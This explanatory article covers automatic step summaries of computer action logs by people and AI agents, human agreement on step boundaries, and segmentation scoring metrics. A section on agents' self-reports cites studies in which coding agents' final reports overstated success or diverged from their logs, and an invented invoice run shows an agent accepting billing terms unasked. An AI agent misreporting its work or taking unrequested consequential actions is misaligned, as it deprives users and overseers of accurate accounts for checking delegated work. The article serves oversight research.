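# Errors in automatic summaries of computer action logs

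## How a log of clicks becomes a short list of steps

An automatic summary of a computer action log is a short list of labelled steps that a program produces from a recording of work on a computer. The worker may be a person or an AI agent, a language model that clicks, types and runs commands on someone's behalf. The recording, or action log, lists events in time order and sometimes includes screenshots. Each event is one low-level action, such as a click, a keystroke or a command. The program divides the events into groups and labels each group, for example "Download the invoice". Each labelled group is one step. Researchers use these summaries to study how people work with software, companies use them to find routines worth automating, and people who delegate work to agents can use them to check that work.

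A summary can mislead even when the log is complete and accurate. Readers mostly see the steps rather than the logged events, so a misplaced boundary between steps or a wrong label changes what they believe happened.

### What a log contains

Action logs have no standard format. In *A Reference Data Model for Process-Related User Interaction Logs*, Abb and Rehse (2022) compared twelve recording methods from the research literature with nine commercial tools and found six recurring attributes: the type of action, the screen element that received it, the application, the element's place in the interface (such as a cell in a worksheet in a workbook), any value the user typed, and the time. Most of the commercial tools keep a screenshot instead of the element's place. Most of the research logs don't record which task an event belonged to, and in the commercial tools a person has to add that by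 hand.

The raw records are hard to read. *ShowUI-Aloha* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) prints excerpts from its recorder. Opening a Word file from a folder produces a click at coordinates (491, 224), a release, a change of active window, a double-click at the same coordinates, another release and, 1.6 seconds later, a second change of window as Word comes to the front. Typing "github" into a search bar produces twelve records, one press and one release per letter, and the H is released only after the U is pressed.

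A log of one work session can contain thousands of events. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 5,831 raw inputs per session for professionals doing realistic office tasks. Merging runs of keystrokes and scrolls, and turning pairs of quick clicks into double-clicks, reduced this to 981. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 1,300 events in an average session of 68 minutes, based on 38 human sessions from the same dataset. The totals differ so much partly because what counts as one event depends on the recorder and the clean-up afterwards.

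Agents' logs tend to be shorter because an agent can enter the contents of a whole file in one action, but they are still long. Logs from the desktop tasks in *AgentHorizon* (2026) have a median of 121 events and a maximum of 358. Logs in *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) average 55 events, and about half of all actions are single clicks.

An action log can be long and contain very few events that matter. A job like formatting a document can take hundreds of actions over ten or fifteen minutes, with stray clicks mixed in, as Verma and Counts (2026) point out in *Abstracting Cross-Domain Action Sequences into Interpretable Workflows*. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run of 98 actions over 22 minutes in which only two changed anything outside the agent's own workspace. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person. Someone reading the raw log has to find those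 two actions among the rest, and people in the user studies reported in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found plain action traces cumbersome to check.

### The invoice example

In an invented example of what can go wrong, a user asks an agent to email September's supplier invoice to a colleague, Priya, and to clear old installers out of the Downloads folder. The log has twelve events.

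| Event | What the agent did | Reference step | Label in the automatic summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opened the supplier's portal | A | Sign in to the portal |
| 2 | Signed in | A | Sign in to the portal |
| 3 | Accepted new billing terms in a pop-up | A | Sign in to the portal |
| 4 | Opened the invoices page | B | Download the September invoice |
| 5 | Downloaded the August file by mistake | B | Download the September invoice |
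| 6 | Opened the Downloads folder | C | Download the September invoice |
| 7 | Selected twelve files | C | Download the September invoice |
| 8 | Deleted them permanently | C | Download the September invoice |
| 9 | Opened the mail program | D | Email the invoice to Priya |
| 10 | Addressed a message to Priya | D | Email the invoice to Priya |
| 11 | Attached the file | D | Email the invoice to Priya |
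| 12 | Sent the message | D | Email the invoice to Priya |

The reference steps come from a reference segmentation, which is a division of the log into steps, usually made by people. Researchers score automatic segmentations against it. In this example, the reference has four steps (actions 1–3, 4–5, 6–8 and 9–12), and the automatic summary has three.

The summary has no boundary between events 5 and 6. A boundary is the point between two consecutive events where one step ends and the next begins. Without it, the summary merges two reference steps into one, an error called under-segmentation. Over-segmentation, which splits one reference step into several, does not occur here. The merged step contains two interleaved tasks, because the clean-up interrupts the work on the invoice. "Download the September invoice" gives the likely purpose of the download, but the agent fetched August's file,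 and "Email the invoice to Priya" repeats the mistake. The summary also puts the permanent deletion under a label about a download, although it is a consequential action, one whose effect is costly, hard to reverse or felt by other people. Accepting the billing terms left a side effect, a change that the stated purpose of its step does not mention. No label mentions the deletion or the new terms, so both are omissions.

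The first step's boundaries match the reference exactly, but the step hides a change to the user's business terms with a supplier.

### From events to steps

Producing a summary takes five stages: recording events, describing each one, placing boundaries between groups of events, labelling the groups and displaying the result. Some systems combine stages, and any stage can lose information.

Some detail disappears before anyone divides the log into steps. When Zhang and colleagues clean their logs, they resolve Backspace and similar keys so that the record contains only the text as finally entered, without words that were typed and then erased. A vision-language model, which reads images as well as text, then captions each action from a screenshot with a red cross marking the click. The caption includes a field for what should happen next, such as a search window opening. This suits captions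 meant to teach an agent to repeat a demonstration, but a reader of a summary could mistake the expected result for an observed one.

Early summarizers that used language models, such as *SummAct* (2024), derived small goals from actions and then an overall intention from those goals. Wang and colleagues made their first cuts without using language, splitting the log wherever the pixels changed a lot from one screenshot to the next. This produced too many cuts (zooming in on a page was enough to trigger one), so a model then merged neighbouring pieces that shared a tool and a goal. They labelled the small goals first because summarizing those gave more accurate labels for the large ones. In the invoice run, switching from the browser to the Downloads folder would change most of the screen, so the pixel test would probably cut before event 6, and the bad merge would have to come from the model's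 second pass.

Verma and Counts first turn the actions into a detailed description in ordinary language before inferring the activity. In a process they call progressive denoising, the early layers drop actions that seem unimportant, which helps remove stray clicks. But a single click on "Accept" in a pop-up looks much like a stray click, so an early layer may discard it, and later layers then cannot label it.

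### MAP: fixed vocabularies and no screenshots

MAP (Multi-level Action Parsing) describes a log at four linked levels. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues built it to compare how blind users, sighted users and agents carry out the same tasks (*Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, 2026).

The lowest level holds operations, such as a click, a keypress or a shortcut. Rules assign these, using a dictionary of about 400 known shortcuts. The second level describes what each action did to the interface and what changed as a result, such as selecting a button and closing a dialog box. Rules supply the function ("select"), and a language model picks the interface elements and the consequence from fixed lists. At the third level, the model groups actions into methods, such as adding page numbers in a text document. The method comes from a fixed list, but the name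 of the thing acted on is free text. At the fourth level, the model groups methods into goals and describes them in its own words, such as "Schedule a meeting".

The model's input is the application, the window title, the screen element and the neighbouring actions. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues leave out screenshots, the task description and the outcome so that the same procedure works on datasets recorded in different ways. Leaving out the user's request prevents the model from copying "September" from it into a label. However, the model also cannot identify the downloaded file as August's unless the log contains the file's name.

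MAP's groups must be unbroken runs of events, a rule known as the contiguity assumption. The model places the third-level boundaries and chooses the labels in a single pass. It is instructed to start a new segment when the objective, completed outcome, active application or web page changes, but not for dialogs, corrections, retries or pauses. The instructions also include the rule "Setup, recovery, and confirmation actions inherit the procedure they support."

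These rules have mixed results on the invoice run. Event 6 moves from the browser to the file manager, so MAP should place a boundary there and avoid the merged step. Event 3 happens in a dialog, so it gets no boundary and takes the name of the surrounding procedure. The second level would still have a line for it, perhaps "select button, close dialog box", which describes the interface correctly but omits the billing terms.

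The second level can label the deletion, because "delete" is on its list of consequences, but the third level's thirteen methods (search, export, open, verify, edit, format, move, dismiss, convert, zoom, checkout, add and filter) include nothing for deleting or sending. The model must choose the closest label or answer "unknown". At the fourth level, each goal must cover a contiguous part of the log. The clean-up falls in the middle of the invoice task, so the fourth level must either split the invoice task into two goals or include the clean-up in a single invoice goal.

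### Task Model Induction: screenshots before and after

Task Model Induction, a system by Jiang and colleagues, starts by using a vision-language model to describe each event. The model receives the recorded operation, the screenshot from that moment and the next screenshot. It describes what the user did, to which document or object, and in which application. A click at (1900.8, 29.5) becomes "bring the Codex app to the foreground". The model also transcribes the visible text, so if the word "August" is legible on screen at event 5, the description may include it. The instructions forbid guesses about hidden motives, allow "not sure" as an answer, and allow the next screenshot to be used only to clarify what changed.

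A language model then segments the log twice. One pass groups events into what Jiang and colleagues call semantic actions, which are runs of events that together make one meaningful change, such as an edit to a form. The model works backward from the end in this pass, because a semantic action ends when the document or folder reaches its new state, and only later events confirm that it has. The other pass groups semantic actions that serve the same local objective into larger units called activities. Here the model works forward, because an activity begins when someone takes up an objective, and the signs of that are in earlier events.

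In the invoice run, the backward pass would reach the deletion first. The deletion explains why the agent had selected the files, and the visit to the folder can then be read as preparation. The forward pass would come to a finished download and then a switch to the Downloads folder, which is a fair sign that a new objective has begun. Neither outcome is certain, since both passes depend on a model's judgement.

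The instructions for the backward pass also require grouping failed attempts with the operation they were meant to complete. If the agent had noticed its mistake and also downloaded September's file, both downloads could end up in one step labeled with the intended result.

Semantic actions and activities are unbroken runs, as in MAP. But a task, the next level up, may include activities from separate parts of the log, so the work on the invoice can resume after the clean-up as the same task.

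Early mistakes are hard to undo. Jiang and colleagues traced failures in their finished task models to the stage where each began, using 1,535 judgements of individual nodes and a hand-coded sample of 120 failures. Errors in describing events, mainly leftover operations of the recording tool and off-task browsing, affected about 9% of the nodes that state objectives. Segmentation errors affected about 6%. Most of these merged two intentions into one activity, and they persisted because no later stage divides the log again. The merged step in the invoice summary is this kind of error. Since each activity belongs to exactly one task, the deletion would be assigned to the same task as the download.

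### Showing the result

The display determines how much of this a reader can recover. Its main setting is granularity, the amount of activity one step covers, from a single click to a whole task. In the preliminary interviews for *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), people found many small steps wordy and disruptive, and large bundles hard to verify. The resulting spreadsheet agent, Pista, pauses when it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later results. Those stopping points depend on what an action does, whereas MAP and Task Model Induction mostly start a new step where the aim changes. A comparable rule for files and accounts would make event 8 its own step, and probably event 3 too.

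Other interfaces offer several levels of detail. *DiLLS* (2026) lets a developer move from activities to actions to single operations, and *AgentGUI* (2026) shows one agent's run in four tabs with different amounts of detail. This layering lets readers reach the individual events, but it helps less when the top label gives them no reason to look further. Few people, for example, would open "Download the September invoice" to check whether any files had disappeared.

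### Summaries from outside and reports by the agent itself

An agent usually ends its work with a message to the user that briefly describes a long run. This message differs from a summary that an outside program makes from the log. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) distinguish between the plan an agent states, the report it writes at the end, and the log of what it executed, which the agent does not write. Across 5,115 coding sessions, the reports referred to about one action in eleven. The further an agent had strayed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log.

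Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports against the records of the work and found that 37.24% made at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after users challenged them, 69.3% overstated success. *MCAIR* (2026) expresses the central failure as a formula, in which a report is unfaithful when φ_exec < φ_report. Here φ_exec is 1 if the log supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as required, and φ_report is 1 if the final report claims or strongly implies completion. Each is otherwise 0.

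These figures don't measure the error rate of outside grouping. An agent writing its report has the request and its own plan, while MAP's model has neither. In the sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied, the median log had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, so most actions went unmentioned. A grouping program, by contrast, has to put every event somewhere, and the instructions in Task Model Induction require each one to appear exactly once. An event can then be left out of the summary only if the label on its group doesn't reflect it. Grouping can also put the boundary between two steps in the wrong place, which a self-report can't do because it doesn't divide up the log.

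If the agent in the invoice run had written, "I sent Priya the September invoice and cleared the old installers," its report would be wrong about the invoice, with φ_exec at 0 and φ_report at 1, but it would mention the clean-up that the automatic summary left out. Both accounts give the wrong month, and a bias toward the intended result may well affect outside summaries as it does self-reports. Showing that would require measurements on outside summaries, preferably of click logs, because both sets of figures come from coding agents, whose logs are mostly commands and file edits.

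## How far people agree on where steps begin and end

In the invoice run, a person placed a boundary between events 5 and 6, but the automatic summary did not. Another careful person might count signing in and downloading as one step, or separate writing the email from sending it. If people divide the same log in many different ways, a program that divides it differently from one person may not have made a mistake.

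Before computer action logs existed, psychologists studied this question by asking viewers to divide films of people doing ordinary things into steps. Researchers later applied the same method to screen recordings.

### Dividing films into units

Psychologists use "event" to mean a stretch of activity with a beginning and an end, not a single click, so "unit" is the safer word for the stretches that viewers mark.

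Newtson (1977), in *Task and Observer Skill Factors in Accuracy of Assessment of Performance*, describes a 1963 experiment by Dickman that closely resembles the grouping of a log. Dickman showed people a film, then gave them a numbered series of cards, each describing one very small action from it. They divided the cards into groups that each made up one "happening". At half of the points between cards, they agreed better than chance on whether a new group began. At other points they varied widely, which Dickman attributed to differences in group size, since some people divided the film by goals and others by subgoals.

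In 1973, Newtson replaced the cards with a button that viewers press during the film whenever one meaningful action ends and a different one begins. The instructions state that "there are no right or wrong ways to do this."

Newtson reports that viewers were highly consistent when they divided the same seven-minute film twice, five weeks apart. But the size of their units changes easily. Viewers can mark the largest or the smallest meaningful actions on request, and they switched to smaller units after something unexpected happened in a film of a man assembling a model of a molecule. In another experiment, viewers watched a man build a tower from construction toys, and some could win money if he finished in time. Those who could win $2.00 marked 12 units on average, compared with 22 for those who could win 25 cents and 21 for those with nothing at stake. Newtson suspected that the larger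 prize made people more aroused and narrowed their attention. Everyone saw the same tape, so a lower count doesn't show that anyone misread it.

Marking the smallest actions also made viewers more confident in their judgments of the person on film and more inclined to attribute the behavior to character, though Newtson did not show that these viewers were right more often.

When people divide an activity into large and small steps, the small steps usually fit within the large ones. In *Perceiving, remembering, and communicating structure in events* (Zacks, Tversky and Iyer, 2001), participants divided videos of routine activities, such as making a bed, into coarse units on one viewing and fine units on another. Coarse boundaries tended to coincide with fine ones, so the units formed a hierarchy. The hierarchy was stronger when participants described the activity while dividing it, so annotators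 who write labels as they go may produce more neatly nested steps than those who only mark boundaries.

People seem to divide activity into steps without being told to. Kurby and Zacks (2008), in *Segmentation in the perception and memory of events*, describe this as an ongoing part of everyday perception that works at several timescales at once. The Association for Psychological Science's *Life Is Better Remembered in Chunks* describes the boundaries as subjective, varying between people but with meaningful overlap.

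### Breakpoints in screen recordings

A screen recording shows a cursor and changing windows rather than hands and household objects. Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Understanding and Developing Models for Detecting and Differentiating Breakpoints during Interactive Tasks*, tested whether people still agree on where steps begin and end. They wanted software to hold back notifications until a user reached a natural pause, which they called a breakpoint.

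Six experienced users each recorded at least an hour of work on their own machines. Two edited documents, two edited images and two wrote programs. Iqbal and Bailey then recruited 24 observers, eight for each kind of work, to watch the recordings and mark coarse, medium and fine breakpoints, which were the ends of the largest, intermediate and smallest natural units. In a pilot, people could tell three sizes apart but no more.

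The observers made 3,074 marks: 756 coarse, 1,050 medium and 1,268 fine. They typically marked a coarse breakpoint when the user turned to something unrelated, such as music or online news; a medium one when the user saved a file, opened another document or moved to a related application; and a fine one when the user finished a search or a copy-and-paste. They did not mark the end of a single sentence or a move between fields in a dialog box, because the user mixed typing, pointing and erasing too quickly to leave many visible breaks. They probably would not have marked the single click that accepted the billing terms in the invoice run either.

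Observers rarely mark a breakpoint in the same second, so Iqbal and Bailey cut the recordings into ten-second bins. They counted a bin as containing a "true" breakpoint of a given size if enough observers had marked that size in it. To set the threshold, they took the average number of marks among bins with at least one, added 1.65 standard deviations and rounded. The threshold ranged from two to five of the eight observers, depending on the recording and the breakpoint size. Only 445 breakpoints met it, about a quarter of the marked bins.

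In all six recordings, the marks clustered in certain bins far more than random placement would produce, so the observers were clearly responding to something in common. But the standard for agreement was low. In five of the six recordings, two of the eight observers were enough to establish a "true" fine breakpoint, so most observers could have not marked it as fine. This count somewhat understates agreement, because it excludes observers who marked the same moment as a medium breakpoint.

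Iqbal and Bailey also asked the six users to mark breakpoints in their own recordings. Some of these did not match any the observers had identified. An observer has to guess what the user knows, such as whether a visit to the mail program was part of the job.

### Kappa and AC1

The percentage of cases in which two people agree is hard to interpret, because they would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

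κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of cases in which the two raters gave the same answer, and p_e is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For yes-or-no questions, if one rater says yes at rate a and the other at rate b, then p_e = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

Gwet's AC1 uses the same formula with a different estimate of chance agreement, p_e = 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of a and b. If nearly every answer is yes, kappa's estimate approaches 1 and AC1's approaches 0, so the two coefficients can differ greatly on the same data. In each of these invented examples, two raters judge 100 cases and agree on 90. In the other ten, each rater is the only one to say yes five times.

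| Both say yes | Both say no | They differ | Agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 | 10 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 85 | 5 | 10 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 90% | −0.05 | 0.89 |

In the middle row, each rater says yes 90% of the time. Two people answering at random at that rate would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of cases. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. For AC1, chance agreement is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, so the result is 0.88.

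The raters in the bottom row never agree on a no. If the goal is to find faults, a kappa near zero describes their performance better than an AC1 of 0.89. Researchers often treat the fall in kappa as a defect, and it can be one when almost every case really does deserve a yes.

Boundaries have the opposite imbalance, since most points between events are not boundaries. A log of 121 events, the median in *AgentHorizon*, has 120 possible boundaries. If two annotators each place ten boundaries and have none in common, they still agree on 100 of the 120 points, or 83%. AC1 is then 0.80 and kappa is −0.09. AC1 is therefore a poor measure of boundary agreement, and raw percentages are not much better.

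Kappa is also limited because it gives every boundary equal weight. If a second annotator divided the invoice run exactly as the automatic summary does, the two annotators would agree at 10 of the 11 possible boundaries, for a kappa of 0.74. They would disagree only on the boundary between the download and the deletion.

### What the 2026 figures measure

Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues needed a human reference to test MAP. Two researchers independently annotated three pilot logs containing 249 actions, giving each action five labels from fixed lists. They used their disagreements to revise the codebook, the written rules for annotators, until they reached a kappa of 0.79, which is conventionally considered substantial agreement.

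The kappa mostly measures agreement about labels for single actions. Three of the five labels name the element that the user acted on, the consequence, and the element that changed, and none of these depends on where a step begins. Only the method and the type of container, such as "edit" and "text document", apply to a whole step. Annotators can agree on both of these and still disagree about the boundaries. If one annotator sees a single long edit and another sees two edits in the same document, both give every action the same method and container. The name of the thing edited would separate the two edits, but that label is free text and the kappa excludes it.

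One researcher then annotated the other 27 logs alone. Those logs contain 2,093 of the 2,342 actions in the test, so about nine-tenths of the reference depends on one person's judgment. The pilot logs all came from one dataset, which includes video and audio of the sessions. Ten of the later logs came from two other datasets without video, and for these the annotator relied on written observations and reasoning stored with the actions. Because the kappa of 0.79 comes from the pilot logs, it is not direct evidence of agreement on those ten.

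Jiang and colleagues had two annotators judge the finished output of Task Model Induction for 20 sessions. The annotators answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a step's description was accurate or whether a subgoal grouped activities that served one recognizable objective. They did not mark boundaries. Over 995 paired judgments, they agreed 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.48 and an AC1 of 0.79.

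These numbers imply that about 83% of all answers were yes. Both annotators said no in roughly 10% of cases, and they differed in 15%. When at least one annotator found a fault, both did only about 40% of the time. Two people could therefore approve of most of an output and still disagree about which parts were wrong. Agreement was somewhat better on the questions about procedures, where kappa was 0.54. On the questions about objectives, where most answers were yes, Jiang and colleagues report an AC1 of 0.86.

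Jiang and colleagues evaluated whether each subgoal starts and ends at points the log supports, but only language models made these judgments. A GPT-5.5 judge passed 79% of subgoals in straightforward stretches of work, compared with about 60% where the user was correcting errors or exploring. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to the lack of a clear finished product in such stretches. Human annotators may well find the same stretches difficult, but the study did not measure this.

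A third kappa, 0.74, comes from Iqbal and Bailey. It measures how far two coders agreed when recording interface features, such as completed saves, in a tenth of the sample, not how far they agreed on where steps begin and end.

### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement is only about how finely to divide the steps. One annotator may divide the download into opening the invoices page and saving the file, while another keeps it whole. Every boundary in the coarser version also appears in the finer one. This is the variation Dickman found, and clear instructions about the size of a step should remove much of it.

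When annotators interpret the purpose of an action differently, they place boundaries that don't nest. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues give the example of a user who opens the Save As dialog and then changes a file's format. Opening the dialog could belong to the procedure before it or to the conversion that follows. Event 6 in the invoice run is ambiguous in the same way. The agent may have opened the Downloads folder to check the file it had just saved, in which case the clean-up starts at event 7. An annotator who can read the agent's plan might be able to settle the question, but the clicks alone may not be enough. Observers marking coarse breakpoints in the 2007 recordings also faced this problem, since they had to judge whether an application was unrelated to the main task.

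Carelessness also causes some disagreement. An annotator may miss a change of window or press the button late, and would correct the error on a second look. Newtson's five-week result suggests that this is a small part of the disagreement in short films. In another of Newtson's experiments, people who counted backward aloud while watching marked 42 units on average, against 45 for undistracted viewers, although they later answered 56% of questions about the films correctly, against 65%. But similar totals don't prove that the marks fell in the same places, and an hour of screen recording takes more patience than a four-minute film.

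A second pass catches carelessly marked boundaries, and specifying how large a step should be keeps annotators from using different sizes. But careful annotators can still disagree if they understand the purpose of an action differently. A single kappa score doesn't separate these three causes of disagreement. To do that, researchers would have to ask the same annotators to repeat their work, then check whether the remaining disagreements nest, with one person's steps fitting inside another's, or cross, with steps that only partly overlap.

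### Human agreement as a ceiling

There is good reason to distrust small improvements in automatic scores near the level of human agreement, because a program that matches one careful person more closely than another careful person does has presumably picked up the first person's habits. But human agreement isn't a strict limit on these scores. Suppose that two annotators each make the majority's choice at 90% of points and depart from it independently at the rest. They agree with each other at 82% of points (0.9² + 0.1²), while a program that always made the majority's choice would agree with each of them at 90%.

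The published numbers don't allow a fair comparison between MAP and the human annotators. In an average log, MAP's method labels matched the human annotation for 79.5% of actions, while the annotators' agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.79. The first figure is a raw percentage for one kind of label, and the second is corrected for chance and covers five kinds together. The annotators could also watch video of most sessions, which MAP's model could not.

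Iqbal and Bailey's statistical models predicted breakpoints from interface activity with 87.1% accuracy for coarse breakpoints and 69% to 76% for medium and fine ones. These tests used breakpoints that had passed the agreement threshold and a sample of bins that had none. A moment that only one observer had marked could not count as a breakpoint, so the tests give little evidence of how the models perform on moments observers disagreed on. Against the users' own marks, accuracy for coarse breakpoints averaged 76.5% and ranged from 40% to 100%. For one programmer's medium and fine marks, it was 14%.

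Annotators can also increase their agreement by adopting a rule. If both start a new step whenever the active application changes, they will divide the invoice run identically, into events 1–5, 6–8 and 9–12, and reach a kappa of 1. That score shows only that both can tell which application is active. The rule gives the deletion its own step but leaves the acceptance of the billing terms inside a long browser step.

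A high kappa doesn't prove that the steps are good, but a codebook is still useful for comparing many people's logs, as MAP does, because the logs must all be cut in the same way, even if some of the cuts are arbitrary. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues present their agreement figures as a measure of how consistently MAP follows their scheme, and they accept that another reasonable annotation may sometimes differ. But a person checking an agent's work needs steps that make costly or irreversible actions easy to find. Two annotators could follow MAP's codebook faultlessly and both include the billing terms in a longer step, where they are hard to notice. Finding out whether a codebook produces useful steps requires tests with readers.

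### Keeping several references

Researchers can keep several segmentations instead of choosing one as correct. In this invented example, three people divide the invoice run into steps. Annotator 1 made the original reference, Annotator 2 treats signing in as part of the download, and Annotator 3 believes the agent opened the folder to check the invoice.

| Boundary after | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Automatic summary |
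|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Event 5 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Event 6 | No | No | Yes | No |
| Event 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The boundary after event 3 is a matter of choice, so a program shouldn't lose much credit for including or omitting it. Every annotator marks a boundary between the download and the deletion, though they disagree about whether it comes after event 5 or event 6. The automatic summary has no boundary in either place, so it is wrong on every annotator's reading of the log.

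Researchers can turn such a table into a score in several ways. They can compare the program with each annotator and keep the best result, which accepts any defensible division but also gives a high score to a program that copies the most eccentric annotator. Averaging over the annotators avoids that but penalizes a program for choices on which people themselves differ. A third method weights each boundary by the number of people who marked it. This preserves information that Iqbal and Bailey's threshold discards, but it needs to treat nearby marks as the same boundary. Otherwise the marks after events 5 and 6 count separately, and a division that all three annotators recognize gets too little weight. Researchers could also keep separate references for coarse, medium and fine steps, and compare a program only with people who worked at the same granularity.

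The main obstacle is annotation time. Annotating the 30 logs for MAP took about 12 hours, or about 25 minutes per log, so five independent annotators would need around 60 hours in total. More annotators would not solve every problem. All three people in the example include accepting the billing terms in a longer step, so a score based on their boundaries could not show that the summary hides that acceptance.

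## Misplaced boundaries and the scores that count them

Researchers score an automatic segmentation by how far it departs from a reference segmentation. Most of the scores come from work on dividing text into topics, where the units are sentences instead of events. The survey *Recent Trends in Linear Text Segmentation* (2024) found that F1, Pk and WindowDiff were the most common. These scores treat slightly misplaced boundaries so differently that two of them can rank the same pair of programs in opposite orders.

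The reference for the invoice run has boundaries after events 3, 5 and 8. Here are four faulty versions of it:

| Version | Boundaries after events | Effect on the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Merge | 3, 8 | The deletion joins the download |
| Late boundary | 3, 6, 8 | Opening the Downloads folder joins the download, and the deletion stays in the clean-up |
| Early boundary | 3, 5, 7 | The deletion joins the email |
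| Extra boundary | 3, 5, 8, 10 | The email becomes two steps |

The summary with the merge is the automatic one from the earlier examples. The merge and the early boundary both put the deletion in a step about something else. The late boundary and the extra boundary don't hinder a reader who wants to know what the agent deleted.

### Exact precision, recall and F1

Precision is the share of the program's boundaries that are also in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's boundaries that the program found. If the program places a boundaries, the reference has r, and m of them coincide, then precision is m/a and recall is m/r. F1 is their harmonic mean, which simplifies to:

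F1 = 2m / (a + r)

The merge has an F1 score of 2 × 2 / (2 + 3) = 0.80, and the extra boundary scores 2 × 3 / (4 + 3) = 0.86. The late and early boundaries each score 2 × 2 / (3 + 3) = 0.67. F1 therefore ranks the harmless late boundary below the merge that hides the deletion.

This happens because a boundary in the wrong place counts as two errors, a false boundary and a missed one, while leaving it out counts as one. Suppose a program has correctly found two of three boundaries, after events 3 and 8, but the position of the third is uncertain. Leaving the third out gives an exact F1 of 0.80. Placing it gives 1.00 if it is exactly right and 0.67 if it is wrong, so placing it raises the score on average only if the chance of being exactly right is above 40%. Tuning a program to maximize exact F1 can therefore lead it to merge steps when the boundary between them is uncertain.

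*Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* (2012) calls exact scores unsuitable for segmentation because they give no credit for near misses and so greatly overstate the error. Human annotators often agree that a boundary exists but disagree by a position or so about where it falls, as the three invented annotators did over events 5 and 6.

Researchers also have to decide whether the end of the log counts as a boundary. *Text Segmentation by Cross Segment Attention* (2020) leaves it out because every program gets it right. Including it would raise the score for the merge from 0.80 to 0.86 and the score for the late boundary from 0.67 to 0.75, though the steps would be the same.

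### Pk and WindowDiff

Beeferman and colleagues introduced Pk in 1999 to give partial credit for near misses. It takes two events that are k positions apart and checks whether they fall in the same step. If the reference and the automatic version disagree, that pair is an error. The check then moves along by one event until it reaches the end of the log. For a log of N events:

Pk = (number of pairs in error) / (N − k)

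Lower values are better. By convention, k is half the average length of a reference step. The invoice run has 12 events in four steps, so the average length is 3 and k is 1.5, rounded up to 2. This gives ten pairs of events, from 1 and 3 to 10 and 12.

The merge fails to separate the pairs 4–6 and 5–7, which the reference separates. The late boundary has errors at 4–6 and 6–8, the early boundary at 6–8 and 8–10, and the extra boundary at 9–11 and 10–12. Each version gets two of the ten pairs wrong, so Pk is 0.2 for all four. According to *Text Segmentation based on Semantic Word Embeddings* (2015), trivial strategies such as placing no boundaries tend to score around 0.5. On the invoice run, placing no boundaries scores 0.6.

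Pk can also miss an error completely. A program might split the download into opening the invoices page and saving the file, which adds a false boundary after event 4. Every pair that straddles this boundary also straddles the real one after event 3 or event 5, so Pk is 0, a perfect score.

Pevzner and Hearst proposed WindowDiff in 2002 to fix this and other faults. It counts the boundaries between the two events in each segmentation and registers an error whenever the counts differ. The extra boundary after event 4 now produces two errors, for a score of 0.2, but the four versions in the table still tie at that score. *Evaluating Text Segmentation using Boundary Edit Distance* (Fournier, 2013) shows the same kind of tie on eleven lines of Coleridge's poem "Kubla Khan", where WindowDiff gives the same score to a missing boundary, an extra boundary and a boundary that is one line off.

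The choice of k matters when steps are short. As Fournier points out, the usual definition doesn't specify how to round. If 1.5 were rounded down to 1, both scores would be 0.09 for the merge and the extra boundary, and 0.18 for the late and early boundaries, so the merge would again score better than the harmless late boundary. The formula in *Text Segmentation based on Semantic Word Embeddings* subtracts one after rounding, which also gives a k of 1 here.

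Errors near either end of a log carry a smaller penalty because fewer windows cover them. An extra boundary after event 11, which would make sending the email its own step, carries a penalty of 0.1, half that of one after event 10. This is a problem for agents' logs because a run may well end with a submission, payment or message. *Segmentation Similarity and Agreement* notes that padding the log with k extra positions at each end corrects it.

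WindowDiff showed a more serious bias when Fournier used it to compare three automatic segmenters on Wilkie Collins's novel *The Moonstone*, which students had divided by topic. It rated all three better than random boundaries. Yet two of them found only about 35% of the students' boundaries, counting partial credit, compared with 47% for the random ones. These two scored well because they placed few boundaries. A score with this bias favors action log summaries that merge separate steps.

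### Boundary similarity

Fournier replaced the sliding window with a direct comparison of boundaries. The method pairs boundaries that coincide, then pairs those that are close enough to count as near misses, and treats the rest as full errors. When all boundaries are of one kind, the formula is:

B = 1 − (A + w) / (A + T + M)

M is the number of exact matches, T is the number of near-miss pairs, and A is the number of boundaries that appear in only one version. w is the total penalty for the near misses. When the maximum distance is 2, as in Fournier's illustration, only boundaries at adjacent positions count as near misses.

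The paper is inconsistent about the size of the penalty. The text divides the distance by the maximum, so a boundary that is one position off costs 1/2. The worked example agrees, giving 0.75 for one match and one near miss. But the printed equation divides by the maximum minus one, which would make the cost 1 and remove the partial credit. Using the half penalty, the invoice run gives:

- merge: 1 − 1/3 = 0.67
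- late or early boundary: 1 − 0.5/3 = 0.83
- extra boundary: 1 − 1/4 = 0.75

Under the printed equation, the late boundary would fall to 0.67 and tie with the merge.

With the half penalty, boundary similarity correctly ranks the late boundary first, the extra one second and the merge last. *Recent Trends in Linear Text Segmentation* suggests using boundary similarity alongside or instead of Pk. The documentation for Fournier's segeval software, *Developer Interface*, also recommends it over Pk.

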